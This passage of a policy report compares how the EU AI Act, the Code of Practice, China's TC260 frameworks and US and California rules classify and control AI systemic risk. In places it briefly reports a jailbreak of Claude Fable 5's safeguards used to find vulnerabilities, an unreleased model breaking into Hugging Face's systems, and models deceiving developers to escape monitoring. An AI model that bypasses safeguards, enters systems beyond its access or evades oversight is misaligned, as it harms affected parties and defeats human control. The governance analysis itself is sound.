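Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose AI model counts as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A model also qualifies if the Commission decides, based on the criteria in Annex XIII, that it has equivalent "capabilities or an impact". The Commission can make this decision on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

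A provider can contest the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but generally not by pointing to its safeguards. In the Commission's view, safeguards can make a systemic risk acceptable, but the model still presents that risk. Hacker and colleagues disagree, arguing that a highly capable model belongs in the systemic-risk category only if it actually poses such a risk, and that one with near-perfect guardrails might not.

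Under the Commission's approach, wide use can help bring a model into the category, but restricting a frontier model to a few vetted hospitals does not remove it. This is sensible for a first filter, because the provider could open the model to everyone a few months later. The provider can still count the restriction in its favour when it assesses whether the risk is acceptable.

The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, give deployment more prominence. According to *Recital 110*, systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach, and also depend on its autonomy, its access to tools, how the provider releases it and whether people can remove its guardrails. *Recital 111* adds that thresholds could take into account how a provider will put a model on the market and how many users it may affect. The Commission can amend the thresholds, but the 10²⁵ figure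 still measures only computation.

### The criteria in Annex XIII

Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists seven criteria for the Commission to consider when it decides whether to designate a model:

| Point | Criterion | Concerns |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Number of parameters | The model |
| (b) | Quality or size of the training data | The model |
| (c) | Training compute, or estimates of training cost, time or energy | The model |
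| (d) | Types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences | The model |
| (e) | Test results, adaptability, autonomy, scalability and access to tools | Both |
| (f) | Impact on the EU market due to reach | Deployment |
| (g) | Number of registered end-users | Deployment |

The Annex assigns no weights to these criteria, and recital 111 calls for an overall assessment. A model trained with modest compute could therefore be classified as having systemic risk if other criteria strongly supported that classification.

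Point (e) treats tools as part of an evaluation of capabilities, although a tool is an affordance in the terminology used here. The difference may matter little in practice. The European Commission has stated that a model's autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive" in a designation. The Commission could therefore treat two models with the same training compute differently if one provider offered only a chat window and the other added a browser and the ability to run code. The Annex does not specify whether tools that customers connect later also count.

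Under point (f), the Act presumes a high market impact once a provider has made a model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Point (g) gives no number, but Röttger and colleagues, in their study for the Commission, suggested a figure much larger than 10,000, perhaps several million users.

The two figures measure different things. If each of 10,000 businesses gives a model to 500 employees or customers, the model reaches five million people, roughly the number the researchers had in mind. With 20 people per business, it reaches 200,000. The researchers also wanted to count only people who send more than a minimum number of requests. Point (f) instead refers to businesses to which the model "has been made available", so a firm that registered and then lost interest might count as much as an airline that uses the model every minute.

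The low threshold of 10,000 registered business users is easier to defend because passing it only creates a presumption about market impact, which is one of seven criteria, and does not by itself classify a model as posing systemic risk. However, registration is a poor measure of use for open-weight models, because a business can download the weights from a public site, or copy them from another firm, without registering with the developer. Points (f) and (g) could therefore miss much of the use of a very popular open-weight model.

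### What the Code of Practice requires

The Act's duties are brief, so independent experts wrote a more detailed guide to meeting them, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Its Safety and Security chapter covers models with systemic risk. Signing the Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, while other providers must show it in other ways. The listed signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not Meta. xAI has signed only the safety chapter.

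The Code repeats the Act's three conditions for a systemic risk as "essential characteristics" and adds six "contributing characteristics" that make a risk worse. One of these is that the risk increases with the model's reach. The other five are that the risk increases with the model's capabilities, develops quickly, sets off further harm, is hard to reverse, and lets a few people or events cause disproportionate damage.

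Signatories must then look for sources of risk. Besides capabilities and propensities, Appendix 1.3.3 lists 13 affordances and other sources, which cover almost every deployment factor discussed so far:

| Factor | Sources of risk in the Code |
|---|---|
| What the model can reach and do | Access to tools, computing power or physical systems; scalability; interactions with other AI |
| Oversight | Level of human oversight |
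| Release and security | Release and distribution strategy; ease of removing guardrails; ease of stealing the model; poor infrastructure security |
| Reach | Number of business users and end-users |
| Surroundings | Balance between attackers and defenders; vulnerability of the affected environment |
| Fit between model and use | Lack of explainability or transparency; inappropriate use |

The number of end-users includes people who use other companies' products built on the model, so if one API customer runs an app with a million users, those users count. The balance between attackers and defenders includes the number, capacity and motivation of people who might misuse the model, so an assessor has to consider them.

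Deployment has less influence on the final decision about whether a risk is acceptable. Signatories normally have to define tiers of systemic risk in terms of capabilities, and may add risk estimates or other measures. The Code thus resembles the compromise that Koessler and colleagues proposed, in which deployment informs the analysis and a capability threshold triggers most decisions. A signatory that considered its users carefully could still set the same tiers for a model with a thousand users as for one with a hundred million.

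The rules for testing are more demanding. Under Appendix 3.2, signatories must test the model with at least the skill of the people who might misuse it, and in a way that matches the context in which signatories expect it to be used. A company that plans to sell its model as a coding agent has to test it with comparable tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model work through a task in many steps), not only in a chat window.

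The expected context also includes the ways people already use similar models, if the signatory knows about them and cannot rule out a similar use of its own model. This is close to the reasonably foreseeable deployment that the previous section recommended for hosted services. Signatories must also gather information from sources such as market analyses and records of past incidents, so the condition "if such integrations are known" should not reward a company for not looking.

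The Code's definition of a model also prevents providers from making tests too easy by assessing only some versions of a model. One model may have several versions, with different tools or safeguards. An assessment must cover all the versions that together create the systemic risk, including the most advanced versions, those same versions with few or no safeguards, and widely used versions. For Anthropic's latest model, this means considering what vetted users can do with Mythos as well as what the public can do with Fable.

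Before putting a model on the market, a signatory sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. In the report, the signatory explains why the risks are acceptable, how it expects people to use the model, and which assumptions are uncertain. It must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would fail.

The signatory has to update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this justification. The Code's examples include:

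- a material change in the model's capabilities, propensities or affordances, for instance through new tools or more computing power for each answer
- a material change in how people use the model or build it into other systems
- a serious incident or near miss with this model or a similar one
- new evidence that the original tests were a poor guide to real use

If the provider makes the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. For other changes it has a "reasonable amount of time". Providers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. No particular number of new users triggers an update. If a report was based on ten million users and the model gained a hundred million, the provider would have to judge whether its justification still held.

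A provider may not know enough to make that judgement. Signatories need only document what they know about how others build the model into their systems. Providers know least about this when the model's weights are open.

The Code's security rules also contain a version of the marginal-risk argument. The Code does not require a signatory to protect a model from theft if at least one open-weight model is more capable. This saves signatories the effort of securing models that are hardly worth stealing. But the rule compares general capabilities, so an exempt model could still be better than any open-weight model at one dangerous task.

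### Can reach make a less advanced model systemic?

The EU AI Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, although a chatbot with 200 million users may do more harm than a frontier model with 2,000. Lawyers disagree about whether a model without those capabilities can be classed as posing systemic risk because it is widely used.

Hacker and colleagues consider three things "specific" could mean. If it referred to whole categories of risk, such as cyberattacks or disinformation, hardly any would qualify, because older models pose them too. If it referred to the level of risk, a familiar risk would qualify when the most advanced models made it significantly more likely or more severe. Or "specific" might only require a connection to capabilities that advanced models have, even if older models share them. The ability to write fluent text would then count, so large-scale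 discrimination or invented facts could easily qualify.

They would prefer this last, most open reading but conclude that the law supports the one based on the level of risk. The risk-based reading fits the Act's definition of risk as a combination of probability and severity, and Recital 110 describes systemic risk as increasing with capabilities. The Commission's guidelines treat high-impact capabilities as specific to the most advanced models, which is hard to reconcile with counting ordinary text generation among them.

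Suppose an old chatbot with 100 million users and a frontier chatbot with 10 million each shift the political views of one user in 1,000. The old one changes the views of 100,000 people, and the frontier one changes the views of 10,000. Under the reading based on risk level, neither effect is systemic, because greater capability has not increased the danger. If the frontier chatbot shifted five users in 1,000 because it was more persuasive, its effect on 50,000 people could count as a systemic risk. The old chatbot's effect still would not, although it would do twice as much harm.

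Hacker and colleagues regard this result as a mistake in the law. They also point out that a model can lose its systemic-risk status because a better one appears, even if people use the older model exactly as before. They suggest separating two questions that the Act combines: whether a risk is systemic, and which providers should have the heaviest duties. Legislators could still exempt small companies or less capable models without implying that those models cannot pose systemic risks.

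Reach may still count indirectly. Hacker and colleagues argue that advanced models can spread discriminatory bias further because people use them more widely and trust them more. On this argument, the risk is specific to advanced models partly because they are widely used. This is plausible for the leading chatbots, but the argument does not cover an old model that stays popular because it is cheap.

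The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter take a narrower view. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they say they wrote it for about 5 to 15 providers. They see the link to the most advanced capabilities as the core of the definition, and want the Commission to state that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier. They also warn that the threshold of 10²⁵ operations could cover hundreds of models within a few years, and suggest raising it, adding measures other than compute, or giving providers a quick way to contest the presumption.

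Their view has a practical basis, because the Code requires extensive testing, outside evaluators and strong security, which may be disproportionate for a modest but popular model. But the number of providers the drafters had in mind cannot determine what the Act means.

The other side has some good arguments based on the text. Article 51 refers to equivalent capabilities "or" an equivalent impact. Recital 111 refers to a model with high-impact capabilities or a significant market impact due to its reach. Points (f) and (g) of Annex XIII would also have little purpose if user numbers could never affect a designation. The European Commission says the power to designate exists because some models may present systemic risks without meeting the compute threshold.

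None of this clearly removes the condition in Article 3(65). Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles, and recital 111 itself starts from the idea that systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities. A compute threshold can miss an efficiently trained model that is highly capable, so the Commission's explanation does not show that reach alone is enough.

Designating an ordinary model for its reach alone could also achieve very little. Its provider would have to assess and reduce systemic risks, but by definition these risks are specific to capabilities the model lacks. The provider could accept the designation and then argue that there was nothing to assess.

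Under the most defensible reading, reach is a secondary factor. It can decide whether a model close to the frontier falls into the category, especially if the model has powerful tools, and it can make a risk more serious once a model is in the category. It probably cannot bring in a model with ordinary capabilities. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative answer.

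The drafters' choice of risks adds to the uncertainty about reach. The Code requires every signatory to consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. It defines manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, which does not clearly include the unintended bias that worried Röttger and colleagues. The Code lists bias elsewhere as a source of risk, but signatories have more freedom to conclude that the risk from bias is not systemic.

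### The case for designating ESM3

ESM3 is a biology model that designs proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, May 2026) argues that the Commission should designate ESM3. The argument has four main steps.

1. ESM3 could help someone make a biological weapon. Qureshi and colleagues divide such an attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier.
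2. It is easy to obtain. Anyone can download the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters. The versions with 7 billion and 98 billion parameters are available only through an API with safety filters.
3. ESM3 is general enough to count as a general-purpose model, because it performs many distinct tasks within biology. Recital 98 treats a model as sufficiently general if it has at least a billion parameters and its developer trained it on a large amount of data in a certain way.
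4. The Commission can designate a general-purpose model below 10²⁵ operations. Annex XIII even mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output.

ESM3 could add to the risk without making any single step easy. If it raised the chance of success at each of four steps by a tenth, the chance of completing the whole attack would rise by about 46 per cent. But Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings are subjective and untested. They also say little about obtaining materials, using a laboratory or avoiding detection, which may be the hardest parts. Other researchers they cite think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to real-world risk.

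The legal obstacle comes earlier, because the Commission can designate only general-purpose models, and its guidelines use the ability to generate language as a criterion. ESM3 generates proteins, and the guidelines give models of physical systems as an example of what falls outside the category. Qureshi and colleagues therefore conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present. They want the Commission to interpret generality more broadly, designate the model, and revise its non-binding guidelines.

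Training compute is another difficulty. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter for each token of data. If the smallest version processed its 771 billion tokens once, training would have taken about 6.5 × 10²¹ operations. To reach even the 10²³ operations in the Commission's rule of thumb, it would have needed to process the data about 15 times. The paper gives a much higher figure, which does not fit this version's stated size. This weakens the claim that the small model easily passes the compute test, although the test is only indicative.

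The case for designating ESM3 depends on its unusual capability in one field and on the availability of a version that people can run without filters, rather than on it having as many users as a chatbot. Annex XIII supports comparing models within a field to some extent, because it refers to state-of-the-art thresholds for each type of input and output. On that basis, ESM3 could be among the most advanced biology models even though it cannot write text. This makes it a better candidate than a popular but ordinary chatbot, provided that the Commission first accepts it as general-purpose.

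Designation would have more effect on the larger versions and on future releases than on the small model, which people have already downloaded. Export controls or a law specific to biotechnology, both of which Qureshi and colleagues discuss, might fit the problem better, but neither yet covers it.

### Models inside large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act deals with reach more directly. It imposes special duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, regardless of how technically advanced they are. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks from illegal content and risks to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children.

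According to Hacker and colleagues, the Digital Services Act addresses harm that spreads horizontally from user to user, while the AI Act addresses harm that passes vertically from a model into the products that companies build on it. A model inside a social network can spread harm in both ways. For example, a false claim may begin as a model's mistake and reach millions of people because the platform recommends it.

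The AI Act and the Digital Services Act overlap when a very large platform contains a general-purpose model. Under recital 118 of the AI Act, authorities should presume that a provider has met the corresponding AI Act duties if the platform's risk management covers the model. The presumption ends if significant systemic risks emerge that the Digital Services Act does not cover.

This avoids duplicate paperwork, but it works only if the platform's assessment includes the model. Vergnolle found that X's annual risk reports did not mention Grok. Hacker and colleagues propose that platforms and model providers assess the model and platform together, including risks that neither would create alone. For a search engine that adds AI answers, this would mean measuring how often the answers are wrong and how often readers stop looking at other sources.

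The Digital Services Act partly fills the gap left by the AI Act's focus on advanced capabilities. If a weak image model causes widespread harm on a very large platform, the Commission can act against the platform without proving that the model is near the frontier. It cannot use the Digital Services Act this way if people use the same model in thousands of small apps.

### Enforcement since August 2026

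The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission can now request information and access to a model, require a provider to reduce risks, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions and use these powers if the discussions fail.

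Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the European Commission will obtain access for its evaluations. The Commission can demand a model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the provider's employees have. It can therefore examine what a model does without its public filters, which the independent testers of Claude Fable 5 could not do. It can also require the provider to switch off logs that would record the tests. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk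 of serious damage and initial evidence of an infringement, but such an order cannot recall open weights that people have already downloaded.

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have designated any model under Annex XIII. Its enforcement announcements name none, although Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires it to publish a list of models with systemic risk. Providers of the largest models still have duties because of the compute presumption. But no designation has yet shown how much weight tools, autonomy or user numbers carry, and no court has had to decide whether reach alone can justify designation.

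The Commission can now enforce the rules for advanced models, but most of the rules for sensitive uses, including the main duties for high-risk uses, do not apply yet. An important exception is the Act's outright bans on certain practices, which already apply.

### The ban on nudification

One of these bans, which took effect on 2 December 2026, covers AI systems that produce sexual or intimate images of people without their consent, or sexual images of children. It applies regardless of training compute, the number of users or how advanced the model is.

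The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added the ban to the AI Act. The Commission's November 2025 proposal did not include it. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the EU's member governments introduced the ban in March 2026, while the European Parliament put forward a similar one. Both proposals came after the wave of sexualised images that Grok made on X. Michael McNamara, one of the Parliament's negotiators, said that nudification apps harm "real people, overwhelmingly women".

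According to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the ban applies to providers in two situations. The first is when the system's intended purpose is to make such material, as with an app that advertises undressing people in photographs. The second is when such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" result and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate safety measures. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) reports that the political agreement in May also covered deployers.

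The rule about foreseeable results matters for general-purpose systems. For example, the provider of an ordinary photo editor cannot avoid the ban by describing it as a tool for holiday pictures if users can repeatedly use it to undress people in photos. The reproducibility requirement seems to protect a provider whose system produces such an image only once, by accident.

Deciding when safety measures are adequate will be harder. If people make a million attempts to undress someone in photos and a filter stops 99.9 per cent of them, the system still produces 1,000 abusive images. The provider could argue that its filter works very well, while a regulator could reply that the provider should have blocked all edits of real people's clothing. Requiring the filter to stop a fixed percentage of attempts would not resolve this, because the number of victims also depends on how many people try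 and how easily they can publish the results.

Which authority enforces the ban also depends on deployment. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Office handles prohibited practices when the same company provides both the system and its underlying model, or when the system is part of a very large platform. National authorities handle most other cases. The AI Office would therefore deal with Grok on X, while a national authority would deal with a small company that built a nudification app on someone else's open-weight model.

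A person who runs such a model at home for private purposes is not a deployer under the Act, so the ban does not directly apply to them and authorities have to rely on criminal law instead. They can still use the ban against companies that turn the model into an easy-to-use app.

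## How China grades AI risk and the United States controls releases

China's main guidance on AI risk starts from the application, whereas the EU's rules for general-purpose models start from the model. In June 2026, the US federal government intervened in the release of a few powerful models by limiting who could use them. California regulates the companies that develop such models, including what they do with them before release.

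### The three factors in China's framework

TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, published its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 on 15 September 2025. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the 2024 version only introduced the idea of grading AI systems. Version 2.0 grades risks as low, moderate, considerable, major or extremely serious, based on application scenario, level of intelligence and application scale.

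Application scenario roughly matches what this report calls deployment context. Level of intelligence mostly concerns capability, although the draft national standard based on the scheme also counts autonomy, which depends partly on a system's permissions. Application scale most closely matches reach, but a regulator could measure it in people, organisations or decisions. Two of the three factors therefore concern deployment, a larger share than in the EU's Annex XIII.

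The framework's preface also says that open, lightweight models have greatly lowered the barrier to deploying AI (Jiang, 2025, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*). *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes version 2.0 of the framework as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. Version 2.0 warns that defects in a base model can spread to the products people build on it, and that criminals can more easily train malicious models. It proposes assessing more carefully how such defects spread, a remedy Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying.

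TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) keeps the three factors. One of its governing principles is to grade risks by dimensions "such as" these, then match countermeasures to the grade. The principle sets no weights for the factors, and its wording allows others. Sheehan and Singer call the scheme in version 2.0 relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic. Each sector's regulators are meant to adapt the framework, so a bank and a hospital may end up with different versions.

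### Legal status and the national standard

The framework is not law, so a company cannot be fined simply for giving its product the wrong grade. The official announcement of version 2.0 describes the framework as a technical document of the standards committee, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

The guidance may still have practical force. In a programme reproduced in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, said regulators can use version 3.0 as a yardstick when they supervise companies. Sheehan and Singer compare version 2.0 with the voluntary risk management framework of the US standards institute NIST, but expect China to turn its guidance into binding rules and standards much faster.

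Ten days after publishing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a national standard on grading, and it published a draft on 15 July 2026. China Briefing, a business publication, gives the deadline for comments as 13 September 2027 and notes that the consultation is unusually long. The year may be a misprint, since 13 September 2026 was 60 days after publication, a common length for such consultations. TC260 does not appear to have issued a final version by early December 2026.

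The draft classifies an application by three attributes that differ slightly from the framework's factors:

- its scenario, such as finance, healthcare, education or public services
- its task, such as generating content, supporting a decision or controlling something autonomously
- its intelligence, meaning how capable and autonomous it is

A grader then places the application in one of five levels, based on how likely each risk is and how severe its effects would be. The highest applicable grade determines the overall level. The three attributes in China Briefing's summary don't include scale, although it could still count towards severity.

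National standards of this type are usually recommendations, but Chinese regulators often use them to judge whether a company complies with binding laws. China Briefing also expects state-owned companies to require the standard in their tenders before any law does. A software supplier that wanted to sell to a state hospital would then have to follow it.

### Grading a shop assistant and a hospital system

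Two hypothetical applications show how the scheme might work. An online shop has an assistant that answers questions from 20 million customers and can issue refunds of up to ¥200. A hospital has a system that reads the symptoms of 300 emergency patients a day and recommends how urgently each needs treatment, but a nurse makes the decision.

| Factor | Shop assistant | Hospital system | Judgement left to the grader |
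|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Retail, usually low stakes | Healthcare, where a mistake can kill | Whether to grade the whole sector or the particular use |
| Intelligence | Holds a conversation and issues small refunds | Interprets symptoms but takes no action | Whether ability counts for more than autonomy |
| Scale | 20 million customers | One hospital | Whether to count users, organisations or decisions |
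| Task, in the draft standard | Content generation with some autonomous action | Decision support | Whether a small refund amounts to autonomous control |

Suppose a grader scores each of the framework's factors from 1 to 5. The shop assistant might get 1 for scenario, 2 for intelligence and 4 for scale, and the hospital system 4, 2 and 1. Any formula that treats the three factors alike, such as taking the average or the highest score, will give both applications the same grade, although the shop assistant can annoy millions of people and the hospital system can kill a few. A regulator who wants to distinguish them has to weight the factors differently or look at the harms directly.

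The draft standard gives an application the strictest grade that any of its risks receives. The shop's most probable problem is a wrong refund, which might happen daily but costs at most ¥200, so it is a low risk. The assistant is much less likely to reveal the addresses of all 20 million customers, but if a grader considers that a major risk, the whole application is graded major.

The shop can change this without changing the model. If the software lets the assistant see only the logged-in customer's orders, a mistake can reveal only one person's address, and the grade could fall to low or general (the draft's second level). China Briefing points out that companies can design a product's scope and human oversight around a target level, which costs less than altering the product later. The incentive works well in this example because the cheapest way to get a lower grade also makes the assistant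 safer.

The hospital has fewer such options. Restricting the system's access to other software would not stop it from recommending that a patient with a heart attack wait. The hospital can reduce the probability of harm mainly by having nurses correct the system's mistakes. If the system underestimates the urgency of one patient in a hundred, it makes three such mistakes a day. If nurses correct nine out of ten, about 110 patients a year still wait too long. "Major" seems a reasonable grade, but a grader who thought that few of those delays would cause lasting injury could defend "relatively serious", the level below. If nurses came to accept nearly every recommendation, the number of delayed patients could approach 1,100 a year, even though nurses would still be making the decisions on paper.

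When an application's most serious risk determines its overall grade, its owner can remove every other risk without improving that grade. A regulator could address this drawback by requiring a separate plan for each serious risk as well as an overall grade.

The same hospital may also have to use another scale. An industry standard that takes effect on 1 November 2026 grades AI risks as severe, high, medium or low (宋, 2026, *推动AI强化安全治理能力，行业标准明确可问责性等八大维度*). The first pilots are to be in finance and healthcare. The risk of a small financial loss to an organisation is low, while a risk that would stop its essential work or leak its key data is severe. These four levels do not match the other scale's five exactly, so "high" could correspond to either "relatively serious" or "major".

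### Why grading by use is difficult

The grade's accuracy depends on the probabilities behind it. *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, describes how companies struggle to calculate how likely AI is to take people's jobs or help someone make a biological weapon. Even ordinary mistakes are hard to count. In the institute's tests, language models made things up in more than 10 per cent of outputs. That rate would greatly overstate the risk at the hospital if nurses caught nearly every mistake, and understate it if the system were worst at recognising the most urgent cases.

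CAICT also found that developers have trouble deciding what to assess, because applications keep changing and their audiences keep growing. The shop might go from 20,000 customers to 20 million without changing its code. China Briefing expects companies to regrade their applications as they change, which suits this problem better than a single assessment at launch. The standard would be more helpful if it specified how much growth requires a new grade.

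Some deployment choices do not fit the three factors easily. CAICT recommends that finance, healthcare and education run models on their own equipment, which keeps sensitive data inside the organisation. It also says that Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models locally, opened a network port by default without requiring a password. A hospital that installed the Chinese model DeepSeek with Ollama to protect its patients' privacy could have let strangers use the system and reach sensitive data. Knowing the scenario, the model's intelligence and the number of patients would not have been enough to identify this risk.

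CAICT notes that a company building on someone else's model often knows little about the model's data and parameters, so it can only add protections around the model. The hospital can test how the system handles typical patients, but it has no good way to find out which kinds of unusual patients were missing from the training data.

### Version 3.0 and AI agents

TC260 published version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that it updates the classification of risks and the measures against them but keeps the same basic approach. The most important change, noted in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), is a dedicated framework for managing the risks of agents.

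TC260 attributes the change to a shift from AI that answers questions to AI that carries out tasks. The new text lists stolen credentials, excessive permissions, tampered tools and corrupted memory as risks of agents. TC260 adds that faulty reasoning can lead directly to real actions when an agent can use the network, run programs and change files, and isolation and monitoring are weak. Stix and colleagues make much the same argument about affordances and permissions. This addition brings the framework closer to the causes of harm than the original three factors do.

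Version 3.0 also lists different weaknesses for open and closed models. Users can remove an open model's safeguards, and the developer cannot repair copies already released. With a closed model, the developer alone sets the safety rules, outsiders have trouble checking them, and users cannot adjust them. The framework does not conclude that either kind should be banned.

Chinese regulators had already moved in the same direction in July 2026, when they introduced new measures on AI ethics, agents and human-like chatbots. Zhao, a partner at Rimon Law, sees them as part of a shift from broad principles to detailed rules.

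China's compulsory rules on generative AI depend more on access than the framework does. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in 2023, cover services for the public in China and exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm. China Briefing counts more than 700 registered generative models by the end of 2025. According to Sheehan and Singer, the main purpose of China's binding AI rules so far has been to control politically sensitive content. This helps explain why a public chatbot has to register while a more dangerous internal system may not have to.

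### The American restrictions of June 2026

The American measures began in June 2026, when an executive order set up a voluntary review of advanced models. Under it, a developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it.

The next measure, the ban on foreign users, was compulsory. It led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 from everyone a few days after their release. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 for some of its users later in June. OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the government had approved. Anthropic restored Fable 5 at the start of July.

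Mythos had weaker safeguards than Fable, but some customers regained access to it sooner. Anthropic knew who Mythos's customers were and could restore access selectively, so this order makes sense if the danger comes mainly from who is using a model rather than from the model's abilities alone.

The government was concerned about cybersecurity because someone had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. If the technique had spread, attackers abroad could have used the public service to get the kind of help that Anthropic meant to reserve for vetted defenders. Cutting off access is faster than repairing a filter, and a government that has just learned of one weakness cannot know how many others there are. These are good reasons for a short suspension, particularly when the provider can restore the service later.

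Anthropic objected that the demonstration revealed little marginal risk, because other models it tested found the same vulnerabilities. The company could not carry out the directive precisely, so it also cut off American hospitals and software firms that there was no reason to exclude.

The company does not oppose government intervention in principle. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a framework that goes from transparency and independent evaluation to giving the government authority to "block or deter dangerous deployments". If an independent evaluator had repeated the demonstration on several models before the directive, the government could have learned within days whether Fable was unusual.

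By October 2026 the government's role in Anthropic's access decisions had narrowed to reviewing applications for Specialized Access jointly with the company. This review affects only a few organisations with an unusual need. By November, Anthropic was again selling its strongest model to the public.

### What control over access assumes

These measures treat access as a cause of risk. The reasoning is sound for an attacker who needs the model and can get it only from the provider, but both conditions have to hold. In an invented case, 1,000 people around the world would use a new model for cyberattacks, and 900 of them are outside the United States:

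| Measure | Attackers who lose access | Of those, attackers without a good substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on foreign users, if half get round it | 450 | 90 |
| Withdrawal from everyone | 1,000 | 200 |

The last column is based on the assumption that 80 per cent of the attackers who lose access can do the same work with another model. Under that assumption, the ban on foreigners prevents 9 per cent of the original misuse. Withdrawing the model prevents more than twice as much, but it also takes the model away from every honest user. If no substitute existed, the ban would stop 45 per cent of the attackers and look much more attractive.

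Nationality is also a crude measure of intent. Roughly 96 per cent of the world's people live outside the United States, and nearly all of them are harmless. A ban based on nationality blocks a Danish engineer who repairs hospital software but not an American criminal. Checking users' identities and records, as OpenAI's limited release and Anthropic's vetting programmes do, costs more per person but wrongly excludes fewer people.

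The 30-day review rests on a different assumption, that the government can learn something in a month and that somebody will act on it. It gives testers time to look for dangerous abilities before attackers have the model, but it does not protect a power company that has to wait for the public release. Even if defenders received the model on the first day, a typical defender would have only about an 18 per cent chance of finishing its repairs before the release and before an adversary found a substitute, using the illustrative rates from Commey's model of withholding.

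A review before release also covers only the product as it is at that point. Anthropic issued Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 between June and early November. If each had spent the full 30 days in review, Anthropic would have had a version under review for about three of those five months. Reviewing only major versions would take less time, but could miss a new tool or a wider permission that matters more than a version change. The review is also voluntary, so a company in a hurry can decline it, and the developer with the weakest safeguards may have the most reason to.

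### California's rules on internal use

Release controls do not cover models that developers use but have not released. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) partly fills this gap. The governor signed it in September 2025, and CAICT describes it as a weaker successor to a bill he had vetoed.

The law covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure for presuming systemic risk. Most of its duties, including those on internal use, apply only to developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million. The law defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a model that only employees use does not count as deployed. The drafters therefore mentioned internal use separately, in three places.

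A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The framework must also explain how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

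These duties match the dangers of internal use better than a count of users would. The law also requires the company to adopt a policy before an accident and follow it, with a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2 per cent of that revenue. Delaying a product by a day often costs more, so the publicity may deter companies more than the penalty does.

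The law treats a risk as "catastrophic" only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must also come about in one of several specified ways, such as a model evading the control of its developer or user. A fault that harms 40 people falls outside the definition, as does a slow leak of customers' data.

The rules on reporting incidents are also narrow. Outsiders had an obvious interest in knowing that an unreleased OpenAI model got into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, but a break-in that hurt nobody and involved no deception would not obviously qualify as a critical safety incident under SB 53. Loss of control over a model qualifies if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can qualify without an injury, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke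 such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer has 15 days to report a qualifying incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

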